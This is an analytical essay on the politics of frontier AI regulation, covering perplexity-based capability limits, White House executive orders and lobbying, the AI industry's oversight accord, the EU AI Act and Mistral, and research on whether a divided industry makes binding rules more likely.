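Here each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For example, if a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16, the square root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so labs that agreed to limit capability would set a minimum perplexity.

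Altman and Greg Brockman developed the proposal in an essay on November 30. They wanted the limits to rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and they said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. OpenAI also promised to publish its perplexity figures over time, although competitors could learn from them.

Diario TI reported that the essay did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that crossed it. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

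Amodei had published the second part of his essay a few hours earlier. He welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick, but he wanted the law to set and enforce the limits because he thought self-regulation was not enough. OpenAI's plan relied on agreement among the labs and gave governments no specific role. Amodei's approach has a much better chance of working if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's could also work in an assurance game, but only if the labs could trust one another's numbers.

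On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This training can make a model better at writing software or carrying out cyberattacks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

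That objection is serious, because labs would have a reason to improve their models in ways the limit did not measure. Adding other tests, as OpenAI suggested, would help if labs did not know all the questions in advance. But the lab with the best score on the chosen measure would reach the limit first, so each lab has a commercial reason to prefer a measure on which a competitor is ahead.

Both companies had at least disclosed figures that competitors usually keep secret. An enforceable agreement would also need a numerical threshold, a common set of tests and someone outside the labs to run them. The evaluators already working inside Anthropic could run the tests there, but they would need the same access at its competitors before any lab could rely on a comparison between them.

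## How access to a head of government stops or reshapes rules

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned their standards body without federal oversight because a White House plan for a similar body had stalled. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk had each reportedly raised concerns about the White House plan with President Trump. In May 2026, a call from David Sacks had reportedly stopped an executive order on the day Trump was due to sign it. None of these four men held an office with the power to block either measure, but all of them could speak to Trump, who had that power.

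### Veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis used the term "veto players" for people or institutions who must agree before a policy can change. He assumed that they accept a proposal only if they like it at least as much as the current policy.

Suppose AI rules range from 0 (no rules) to 10 (strict). The present policy is 2, and the president's staff propose 6. A president whose ideal is 5 is three points away from the present policy, so he accepts anything up to three points on the other side, which is 8. The proposal of 6 passes. If his friends persuade him that 3 is ideal, he is only one point from the present policy and accepts nothing stricter than 4. For a president who wants rules at least as strict as the present ones:

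**strictest rule he accepts = 2 × his ideal − present policy**

| President's ideal | Strictest rule he accepts | Closest the staff can get to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | No change |

Moving the president from 5 to 4 changes nothing, because a proposal at 6 still passes, but moving him from 4 to 3 forces the staff to lower their proposal by two points. A single conversation can therefore matter a great deal if the president is already close to refusing, but otherwise very little.

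A friend can also stop a rule without changing the president's ideal, by convincing him that the rule is stricter than it looks. A president whose ideal is 5 would accept a 6, but not if he thought it would soon become a 9. Or the friend can write a proposal himself. Tsebelis stressed this advantage because the proposer can choose their favorite version among those the veto players would accept.

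Access to a president helps companies most when only his approval is needed. A federal law needs the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the president, and the companies that wanted to override state AI laws failed in Congress even with Trump's support. An executive order needs only his signature, although courts may later strike it down.

### The order Trump did not sign

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 alarmed the administration because the model seemed able to find weaknesses in much of the world's software. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. White House staff drafted an order on testing such models and consulted the industry on the text.

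The draft asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release, for up to 90 days. The Office of the National Cyber Director and other agencies would have had 60 days to design the tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Companies could refuse to take part. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, noted that a clause in the leaked draft ruled out using the order to create a compulsory licence. The only mandatory provision he found required the attorney general to prosecute people who used AI to break into computers.

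Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday, May 21, and some executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. A few hours before it, he told reporters that he had postponed the signing because he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

Politico and other outlets reported that Sacks had called Trump that morning, surprising White House staff. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that officials had believed Sacks supported the order, but that the night before he began warning that the voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory. The clause against licensing did not fully address this concern, since a later president or Congress could have removed the clause.

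The Washington Post reported that Musk and Zuckerberg also played a part in the decision. Musk called this false and wrote that he still did not know what was in the order. He said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Görgen's summary of the Post's reporting places all three men's calls between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But enikos.gr's *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of the same reporting, attributes a different sequence to one of the Post's sources. In that version, Trump postponed the signing after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders, spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg that afternoon, and then told his staff the order could not go ahead.

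The Greek version could reconcile much of the conflict between the accounts, because Musk and Zuckerberg might have played no part in the postponement but later helped turn it into a cancellation. The evidence for Sacks's influence is stronger, since he appears in every account and called before Trump spoke to the press.

### The order Trump signed

According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by the Hindustan Times, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were unhappy that Trump had dropped the order. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could badly damage the banking system. At their urging, Trump signed a slimmer version on June 2, without a ceremony.

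*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences between the two texts. The government's period of early access fell from a maximum of 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had pushed for 14. The commerce secretary also gained a role in the consultations.

If Sacks's call caused the change, it delayed the order by 12 days and cut the maximum review by two-thirds. The reviews had always been voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction, but told O'Brien that it gave the director of the National Security Agency too much discretion over which models to examine. He feared the government could use this power against companies it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic.

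The reviews soon became harder to refuse than the text of the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, which gave its competitors a good reason to volunteer for review. Fortune (2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic on security before the models returned, and worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9. Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that month.

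A White House official told Semafor that officials had finished the detailed framework for the reviews by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework. Companies outside the briefings might therefore have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not seen. This favored companies with good White House contacts, whatever their views on regulation.

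### The industry-funded regulator

The next dispute was over Demis Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded testing body, on which he briefed White House officials during the summer. Musk's part is easy to misread unless the dates are clear:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 14 | Hassabis publishes his proposal, which Musk praises |
| Mid-August | White House officials present a version to Trump and, separately, to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic |
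| Week of August 17 | Trump and Zuckerberg discuss it by telephone |
| August 21 | Sacks promotes a voluntary alternative on his podcast |
| August to early September | Huang and Musk also tell Trump their concerns |
| September 12–14 | Amodei publishes his essay on pace, and Musk endorses it |
| September 14 | Trump says the only AI regulation needed is a "strong and smart president" |

Musk's lobbying thus came before he wrote that "Dario is right". His positions are compatible, since someone can want slower development and still distrust a particular overseer. The lobbying is harder to reconcile with his praise for the plan in July. He may have changed his mind when the White House began to discuss who would run the body. People familiar with the conversations told the Journal that he, Zuckerberg and Huang worried about who would be chosen and about concentrating power in OpenAI, Anthropic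 and Google.

Politico's sources disagreed about what Zuckerberg wanted. According to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*, a senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person said he had not asked Trump to reverse course, only to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch approach. If the second person is right, Zuckerberg was trying to shape the regulator rather than stop it. A regulator run by such people might have had the same formal powers but used them much less.

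Sacks suggested copying the film industry, whose trade association rates films without a law requiring it. *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, a Chinese report by 张, says Sacks credited the film ratings with preventing more intrusive government intervention and believed Musk supported his idea. Musk did not respond to a request for comment.

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, often pushed for more oversight than Sacks wanted. Officials met almost daily to discuss possible safeguards and held regular calls with Altman and Anthropic executives. The Journal reported that some officials privately looked into Sacks's investments to see whether he could profit from blocking regulation, but it did not say they found anything improper.

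Both sides in the industry therefore had access to the White House, but Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk took their objections directly to Trump, while the labs that favoured more oversight worked largely through his staff. Some officials told AI companies that they could not build a consensus while chief executives kept contacting Trump themselves. In the end Trump did not agree to set up the body.

### Whether the calls changed Trump's mind

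Almost everything known about these conversations comes from anonymous sources. The Journal's account of the May call is second-hand, since its sources said Wiles had told others that Sacks persuaded Trump. Wiles was on the losing side, so she had reason to attribute the decision to a last-minute intervention rather than to a weakness in her staff's draft.

The story may have had few witnesses, even though many outlets repeated it. The Greek, Chinese and Indian reports all rely on a few American ones, whose sources may have heard the story from the same colleagues. The two sources on Zuckerberg's August call disagreed about what he had asked for. The denials may also be unreliable, because Musk and Meta had reasons to avoid seeming to control the president.

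Trump may also have held these views already, as his earlier orders against Biden's AI rules and state AI laws suggest. Even the order he did sign in June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Presidents tend to talk to people they agree with. According to Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*, a Romanian version of Politico's report, it was Trump who called Zuckerberg in August. He may have wanted advice, or support for a decision he had nearly made.

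The evidence of influence is stronger for May than for August. In May Trump had let his staff invite executives to a ceremony, so he presumably intended to sign, and he changed his mind within hours of Sacks's call. But he may have read the draft closely only that morning and would have disliked it even without the call. In August he had not committed to anything, and he could stop the regulator by not approving it.

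The June order is evidence that Trump's friends in business could not block everything they opposed, since Wiles and Bessent revived most of the May draft in under two weeks. Successful calls are also more likely to reach the newspapers than calls that Trump ignored, so the published record probably makes access look more powerful than it is.

Call logs and dated drafts would help show who spoke to Trump before each decision and what changed afterwards. But the public generally cannot request a president's records until five years after he leaves office.

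### The White House accord

Zuckerberg next helped write an alternative. At a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping in late September, he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they talked about AI regulation. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With* (2026), which retold Semafor's reporting, Zuckerberg then discussed with Huang principles the main AI companies could accept. He sent a draft to other executives before they had lunch with Trump on September 29, and Huang helped win their support.

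The evidence for Zuckerberg's role is better than the evidence about the phone calls. In *‘This is a start’*, Stan (2026) reports that Semafor had one source for its account and two who confirmed it, while Politico had five, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also shaped the text. All of these sources were unnamed, but several executives received the draft, so more people could have known about it than about a private call.

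Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang of Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for their companies. "Super intelligence" was the term Trump had adopted for AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nadella had supported outside auditors earlier that month, so opposition to audits probably does not explain why Microsoft didn't sign.

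*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The accord had no timetable at first. On December 3, officials from Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and announced the dates below, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline announced in December |
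|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking | Announce plans for technical controls by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Let an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
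| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports | "Aim to" hold a meeting on compliance by January 31, 2027 |

*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement as describing the plans due in December as "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls. So companies can meet that deadline before most of the controls exist.

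The accord is close to what Zuckerberg had wanted. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Hassabis's plan would have given every lab the same outside tester. Under the accord, companies find their own auditors and report to committees of their own boards. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on its board, which limits how independent such a committee can be.

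All six companies also accepted outside evaluators, as Amodei had asked. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu interpreted as declaring the job done. Zuckerberg also called the accord a start, but he meant a start on standards that the industry could agree on. The accord's wording, that it "may make sense" to turn the controls into law over time, allows for both views.

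Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Unlike the Illinois audit law, the accord has no penalties, so if one of the six companies breaks its promises, the government will have to rely on publicity or on other powers, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic. But the Illinois audits do not start until 2028. If the companies keep their promises, they will have auditors more than a year earlier, and in every state.

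In Tsebelis's terms, Zuckerberg had moved from influencing a veto player to making the proposal. A president who wanted only slightly stricter rules could have accepted several versions, and Zuckerberg offered him one that required no new regulator. The companies that preferred Hassabis's plan then had to either sign a safety pledge or refuse it in front of the president.

### Mistral and the EU's AI Act

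The European Union had a similar dispute in 2023, but the company with access to a head of government got less of what it wanted. Mistral, a French AI company founded that April, was becoming France's main hope of competing with the American labs. Its adviser and shareholder Cédric O had been President Emmanuel Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022. In September 2023, O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined a committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

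EU institutions were then negotiating the AI Act, a law covering all kinds of AI. The European Parliament wanted it to cover foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many uses. On November 10, French, German and Italian officials opposed binding rules for these models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting. Euractiv, a news outlet that covers the EU, cited unnamed sources as saying that Mistral and O were behind the French position. It also reported that Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, had influenced the German government.

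Mensch said publicly that the law should regulate products that use AI rather than the models underneath. The three governments made much the same argument in a joint paper later that month, which proposed codes of conduct without penalties at first. The final Act adopted only part of this approach:

| | Parliament's position, June 2023 | French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
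|---|---|---|---|
| All such models | Assess and reduce risks, document the model, register it with the EU | Publish basic information under a code of conduct | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data, with some exemptions for open models |
| The most powerful models | No separate level | No separate level | Test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft |
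| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

France and its allies therefore blocked the Parliament's broad risk duties for every foundation model, but the law still contains binding rules. Its stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The model Mistral released that autumn was far below this threshold. The law also kept codes as a way for companies to show compliance. When Trump's May 2026 order collapsed, Gulf News noted that the EU already had binding duties on safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

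Persuading Macron was useful to Mistral, but he was only one of the people whose agreement mattered, which helps to explain why Mistral's access achieved less than Zuckerberg's. No single government can block an EU law of this kind. Blocking one takes at least four governments that represent more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47% but still needed another country. The Parliament could also have rejected a deal without rules for foundation models, which would have endangered a law that most governments wanted.

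The evidence of influence has the same weakness here as in Washington. The governments' joint paper is a good record of what they wanted, but the evidence of Mistral's role in it comes largely from unnamed sources. Macron had been promoting French AI since 2018, long before Mistral existed, and could have opposed the rules without any lobbying. Italy took the same position, though it had no company of Mistral's standing to protect. After negotiators reached a deal on December 8, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. France still joined the other member states in approving the text in February 2024.

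Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new model whose weights it did not publish. Some members of the European Parliament objected that the company had argued for lighter rules as an independent European champion of open models. Mistral was a young company and may have needed money and computing power, so the partnership does not show that it had misled anyone. But governments that had weakened the rules partly to protect a European alternative to the American companies had no guarantee that Mistral would stay independent of those companies.

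## Whether a divided industry makes regulation likelier

In 2026 a White House plan to test frontier models failed even though three leading labs favoured it. In 2024 the EU approved binding rules for such models despite resistance from Mistral and three large governments. Both outcomes fit poorly with the common view that regulation becomes more likely when companies disagree about it.

A divided industry plausibly makes regulation more likely. If one lab says a rule is workable, a legislator can cite it to answer another lab that calls the rule impossible. Companies that disagree also cannot pool their money. But division might also produce deadlock if each group of companies blocks the rules the other prefers.

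### Money, opposition and the White House

The broadest evidence comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), a study of 98 issues before the US federal government. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. To avoid studying only famous fights, they asked each lobbyist about the issue he or she had dealt with most recently. They then sorted everyone involved into 214 "sides", each with a shared goal, and followed the issues for four years.

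Most attempts to change policy failed. After four years, policy had not changed on 58 issues, had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27. The side with more money or other resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

Most policy fights were fairly even, because rich groups often allied with poor ones and a strong campaign tended to provoke a strong response. Money seemed to matter more when one side was much richer. Among groups with a large financial advantage, defenders of existing policy won six times out of seven, while challengers won five times out of twelve.

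The administration's position mattered more. In a statistical model that held other factors constant, the side defending existing policy had an 88% chance of preserving it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. The side seeking change had a 24% chance of getting some of it within two years, but only a 6% chance if the administration defended existing policy.

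Businesses were on opposing sides of most of the 98 issues, so division alone cannot be enough to change policy. It may still help. Carmakers joined environmentalists in supporting a rule to reduce sulphur in petrol, and the government adopted it over oil refiners' objections, though the scientific case was also unusually strong. Division can also cause deadlock, as on the 22 issues where several sides wanted change but worked against one another.

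Baumgartner and colleagues also tested whether opposition from organised interests reduced a challenger's chances. They found no clear effect, but the margin of error was wide, running from opposition cutting the odds of success by about two-thirds to more than tripling them. The study therefore doesn't show whether a bill gains much when a company stops opposing it. It also covers only issues that somebody was already lobbying on, and existing policy may reflect earlier victories by the rich.

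### When business is united

Unity alone may not protect business from regulation. In *American Business and Political Power*, Smith (2000) studied American lawmaking after the Second World War and found that united business lost legislative battles unless the public supported it. The issues that unite companies across the economy, such as taxes, air pollution and product liability, also attract the most media attention, so voters learn about them and can punish politicians who ignore public opinion.

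The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws followed a similar course. Large technology companies wanted it, but it lost badly once it became a public fight. However, the issues that united business in Smith's study also drew public attention, so his finding does not show what a united industry could achieve on an issue few people notice. Smith also studied issues that united business as a whole, whereas frontier rules directly affect only a few companies, and most other businesses have little reason to join in.

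Smith found that companies gained most when they worked with think tanks and similar groups to change what the public believed. If that holds for AI, the labs' public essays and advertising may matter as much as their lobbying.

### Varied coalitions in committee

A lab that supports a bill also makes the bill's coalition more varied. Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, tested whether variety makes a bill more likely to be considered by a committee, its first major obstacle in Congress. He used 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 and a record of which organisations supported and opposed each one.

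He measured variety by counting the different industries and causes on each side. Three drug companies count as one, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three. A bill's score is the supporters' count minus the opponents' count.

Moving from a low score to a high one, a difference of about 18 industries or causes, raised the chance of committee consideration by 9.3%. A comparable increase in the number of supporting organisations, without more variety, lowered it by 10.8%. Campaign contributions had no clear effect. Based on the estimates in Lorenz's main model, one more supporter from a new industry raises the odds of consideration by about 2%, while one from an industry already represented lowers them by about 1%. This calculation leaves out campaign money and assumes that supporters already outnumber opponents.

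Lorenz thinks this is because committee chairs have little time and prefer bills that can advance further. Support from many industries suggests that many legislators will find something in the bill for their districts. He adds in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that varied support helped more when different parties held Congress and the White House, as they will from January 2027. He gives the 2017 Republican tax cuts as an example of a bill that passed with fewer but more varied supporters than opponents.

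The result may partly reflect the bills themselves, since a bill that solves a widely felt problem will attract varied supporters and would probably advance without their lobbying. Groups may also take a position on a bill because it is already advancing, although Lorenz controlled for the number of groups involved and saw no reason why latecomers would consistently favour the bill. A bill that a committee considers may still be far from becoming law.

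The main limitation for AI is that Lorenz's measure does not capture splits within an industry. If OpenAI supported a bill and Google opposed it, their industry would count once on each side and cancel out. His findings are therefore better evidence about alliances like the one that defeated the moratorium than about disputes between labs.

A diverse coalition may also have more influence after a law passes, when agencies write the detailed rules. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) examined nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but not from coalitions that were merely bipartisan or dominated by business. An alliance of left and right might therefore have less influence on the Commerce Department than it had on the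 Senate.

### What AI companies ask for

Research on AI itself mostly describes what companies say they want. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 responses to a consultation the European Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. Businesses, campaign groups, researchers and unions all supported some mandatory rules. But businesses were less worried about AI than the others and wanted laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries.

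This fits the later resistance from France, although Mistral did not exist at the time of the consultation. It also shows why a company's support for "regulation" tells us little until there is a specific text to support or oppose. The consultation took place two years before ChatGPT and concerned AI in general, so the responses cannot show how frontier labs would divide over rules for frontier models.

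Comments on President Trump's AI Action Plan are closer to the present dispute. In early 2025 the administration asked the public what the plan should contain, and NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) examined 45 of them closely and used a language model to classify the full set. It found that the technology industry generally wanted light regulation but was "far from monolithic". Older companies that sell to businesses often stressed responsible use, while frontier labs and internet platforms tended to stress speed. Anthropic was an exception and argued for safety.

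The companies' specific requests reflect the same division. Tech Brew (2025) reports that OpenAI complained about a patchwork of regulations and that Google wanted protection from liability for how people use its models. Anthropic asked the government to develop better tests and keep its AI Safety Institute. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reports that Google also wanted federal rules to override state AI laws. Meyer's *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (2025) notes that Meta, unlike its peers, had not publicised its proposals.

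The close reading by Carvão and colleagues is more reliable than their classification of the full set. In their trial, two language models agreed on the type of organisation about 99% of the time and on its outlook 85% of the time. But the instructions named every company that counted as "Big Tech", which made the type easy to identify, and two models can agree on a wrong answer. Carvão and colleagues also put trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan in the "civil society" group, which makes the comparison between industry and everyone else less clear.

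Public comments are also a poor guide to how companies persuade officials. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that civil society organisations cited two to three times as much evidence of every type as businesses did. Companies may save their best information for private meetings, or they may rely on access more than evidence.

### Coalitions between simulated companies

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict alliances by having language models play the companies and governments. Each model received a file of public records about its role, such as past votes, lobbying reports and lawsuits. It could then propose a joint action to another participant without seeing that participant's proposals. If two participants proposed to each other, the researchers counted them as a coalition.

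The simulation produced 74 proposals across 15 laws and policies. Of these, 14 matched, forming seven coalitions. One paired Anthropic with OpenAI on California's SB 1047, and another paired Anthropic with California's governor on SB 53. The SB 53 coalition resembles what happened, but the SB 1047 coalition does not, because OpenAI opposed that bill and Anthropic cautiously favoured it, although the two might have agreed on particular amendments.

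A match shows that two models, given different files, found a shared interest, but not that the real companies noticed it, trusted each other or would have accepted the drawbacks of acting on it. In another match, simulated versions of Nvidia and Microsoft offered to supply a research programme together. The real companies both contributed to a government programme, but each made its own commitment, as did four other firms.

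The results also depended heavily on the instructions. In a separate exercise on chip exports, none of the 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese participants. When the researchers told the models to work across that divide, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Real companies don't choose their allies based on the wording of a prompt, so these results may not apply to them.

Le and colleagues tested their system's forecasts of which proposals would pass, averaging its accuracy on proposals that passed with its accuracy on those that failed. Forecasts based on a proposal's text scored 0.80, while forecasts based only on its jurisdiction scored 0.86. Adding the events that preceded the proposal to its text raised the score to 0.89. A version with interacting participants scored 0.96, but the researchers discounted it because information about the outcomes had leaked into it.

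Such a simulation is useful for suggesting alliances that an analyst might have missed. It is very weak evidence about why real alliances formed, because the models work from public records, have little information about private negotiations, and may have been trained on text that reports the outcome. For a fairer test, the researchers saved 68 predictions about pending measures, which they can check after the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

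### Nine AI cases

The AI cases provide a direct but rough test of the claim. In the table, a case fits if the labs were divided and binding rules followed, or if the labs were not divided and no binding rules followed. For the moratorium, the survival of state rules counts as success. The ratings for variety and public attention are judgments, and another analyst might change several of them.

| Case | Labs divided? | Supporters of stricter rules | Main veto | Public attention | Binding rules? | Fits? |
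|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2023–24 | Not visibly | European Parliament, some governments | Parliament; a group of governments | High | Yes | No |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | Varied: safety groups, researchers, actors | Governor | High | No | No |
| Federal moratorium, 2025 | Yes | Very varied: governors, unions, child-safety groups | Senate | High | State rules survived | Yes |
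| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Yes | Varied: more than 90 groups | President | Medium | No | No |
| SB 53, 2025 | Yes, mildly | Advocacy groups, Anthropic | Governor | Medium | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act, signed version, 2025 | Not visibly | Safety advocates, two labs | Governor | Medium | Yes | No |
| White House order, 2026 | Reportedly | Officials, some labs | President | Medium | No, voluntary | No |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Yes | Safety advocates, two labs | Governor | Low | Yes | Yes |
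| White House testing body, 2026 | Yes | Officials, three labs | President | Low at first | No | No |

The groups in the Action Plan row are those that the AI Now Institute listed as supporters of a rival "People's AI Action Plan", which they launched in July 2025, just before Trump announced his own plan.

Only three of the nine cases fit the claim that a divided industry makes regulation likelier. Two of the ratings are especially debatable. Companies lobbied hard over the original RAISE Act, so the labs in that case could count as divided. The White House order became harder to refuse than its text suggested, so it could count as a binding rule. With both changes, five of the nine cases fit, which is still about what chance would produce.

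The cases also offer no useful comparison with an undivided industry. Binding rules followed in three of the seven divided cases and in both undivided ones. If chance alone determined which five of the nine cases led to binding rules, both undivided cases would be among them 28% of the time. Those two industries may also have been divided, because companies do not always publish their positions.

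Variety among supporters is no better a predictor of success. Of the three cases with the most varied supporters, only the moratorium case was a success. This does not contradict Lorenz, since SB 1047 passed its committees and both houses before the governor vetoed it. A varied coalition can help persuade a legislature and still fail to persuade a governor or a president.

Outcomes differed most clearly by who held the veto. Binding rules failed in all three cases that depended on the president, and they were adopted or survived in five of the other six. If the four failures had been spread at random across the nine cases, all three presidential cases would have been among them about 5% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the pattern was noticed only after the cases were laid out, and all three presidential cases involved the same president. But the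 pattern agrees with what Baumgartner and colleagues found about the White House in a much larger sample.

Division may also be the wrong thing to measure. If *s* is the share of labs that support a bill and the rest oppose it, a simple measure of division is:

**division = 4 × s × (1 − s)**

Division is measured here on a scale from 0, when all the labs agree, to 1, when they split evenly. Suppose five labs all oppose a bill. If one switches to supporting it, division rises from 0 to 0.64, and if a second follows, to 0.96. But if all five come to support the bill, division falls back to 0, even though the bill's chances are then at their best. So a lab's defection could help a bill by reducing opposition, even if division itself has no effect. The Illinois audits and the signed RAISE Act both fit this simpler explanation, since the two labs most involved supported them.

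The nine cases are also a biased sample, because they are all fights that attracted attention and left some record of what the labs wanted. Bills that died because every company quietly opposed them would be the best evidence for the claim, but they are the most likely to be missing. The sample also leaves out federal bills still pending in December 2026 because they have no outcome yet.

### Rival explanations

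Americans strongly favour AI rules. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% wanted mandatory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Public support helps explain why so many legislators voted for the state bills. It cannot explain why Illinois required audits in July 2026 while the White House abandoned its testing body two months later, because public opinion hardly changed in between. Smith's work suggests that opinion has the most effect when voters can see the decision, and the argument over the testing body took place largely in private.

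The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 helps explain the stricter federal bills that followed. But the Senate had rejected the moratorium a year earlier, all three state frontier laws had already passed their legislatures, and the testing body still failed after the attack. AI incidents may therefore affect when politicians propose rules more than whether those rules survive a veto.

Democrats governed California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their laws. They also governed Virginia and Connecticut in 2026, when Virginia approved a study of independent organisations that assess AI systems and Connecticut approved a pilot programme for them. Party control could explain much of the difference between these states and Trump's White House, but it does not explain why a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 or why a Republican Senate rejected the moratorium.

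**Weaker bills.** The three state laws may have passed because they demand much less than SB 1047 did. This explanation fits the state cases well, but the EU passed stricter rules than the states did, and the White House could agree even on voluntary reviews only after shortening them. Weaker requirements seem to help most when the person with the veto wants some kind of rule.

These explanations overlap. A public incident can change opinion, opinion can change which party wins, and a weaker bill can gain the support of both a governor and a lab. Nine cases are far too few to estimate each factor's separate effect, so a close comparison of two similar cases may reveal more.

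### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's two bills are the most similar pair with opposite outcomes. They came a year apart and used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but Governor Newsom vetoed one and signed the other.

| | SB 1047, September 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Author, governor and ruling party | Wiener, Newsom, Democrats | The same |
| Main duties | Prevent unreasonable risks, undergo audits, be able to shut models down | Publish safety frameworks and report incidents |
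| Anthropic | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Said it did not oppose it, but sought changes |
| Expert advice | Newsom had not yet appointed his working group | The group had published its report |
| Federal rules | Biden's order required reports on safety tests | Trump had revoked that order |

Factors that were the same for SB 1047 and SB 53, such as Newsom's party and Wiener's involvement, cannot explain why Newsom changed his mind. Division among the labs is also a poor explanation, because they were more openly divided over SB 1047, which failed, than over SB 53, which became law.

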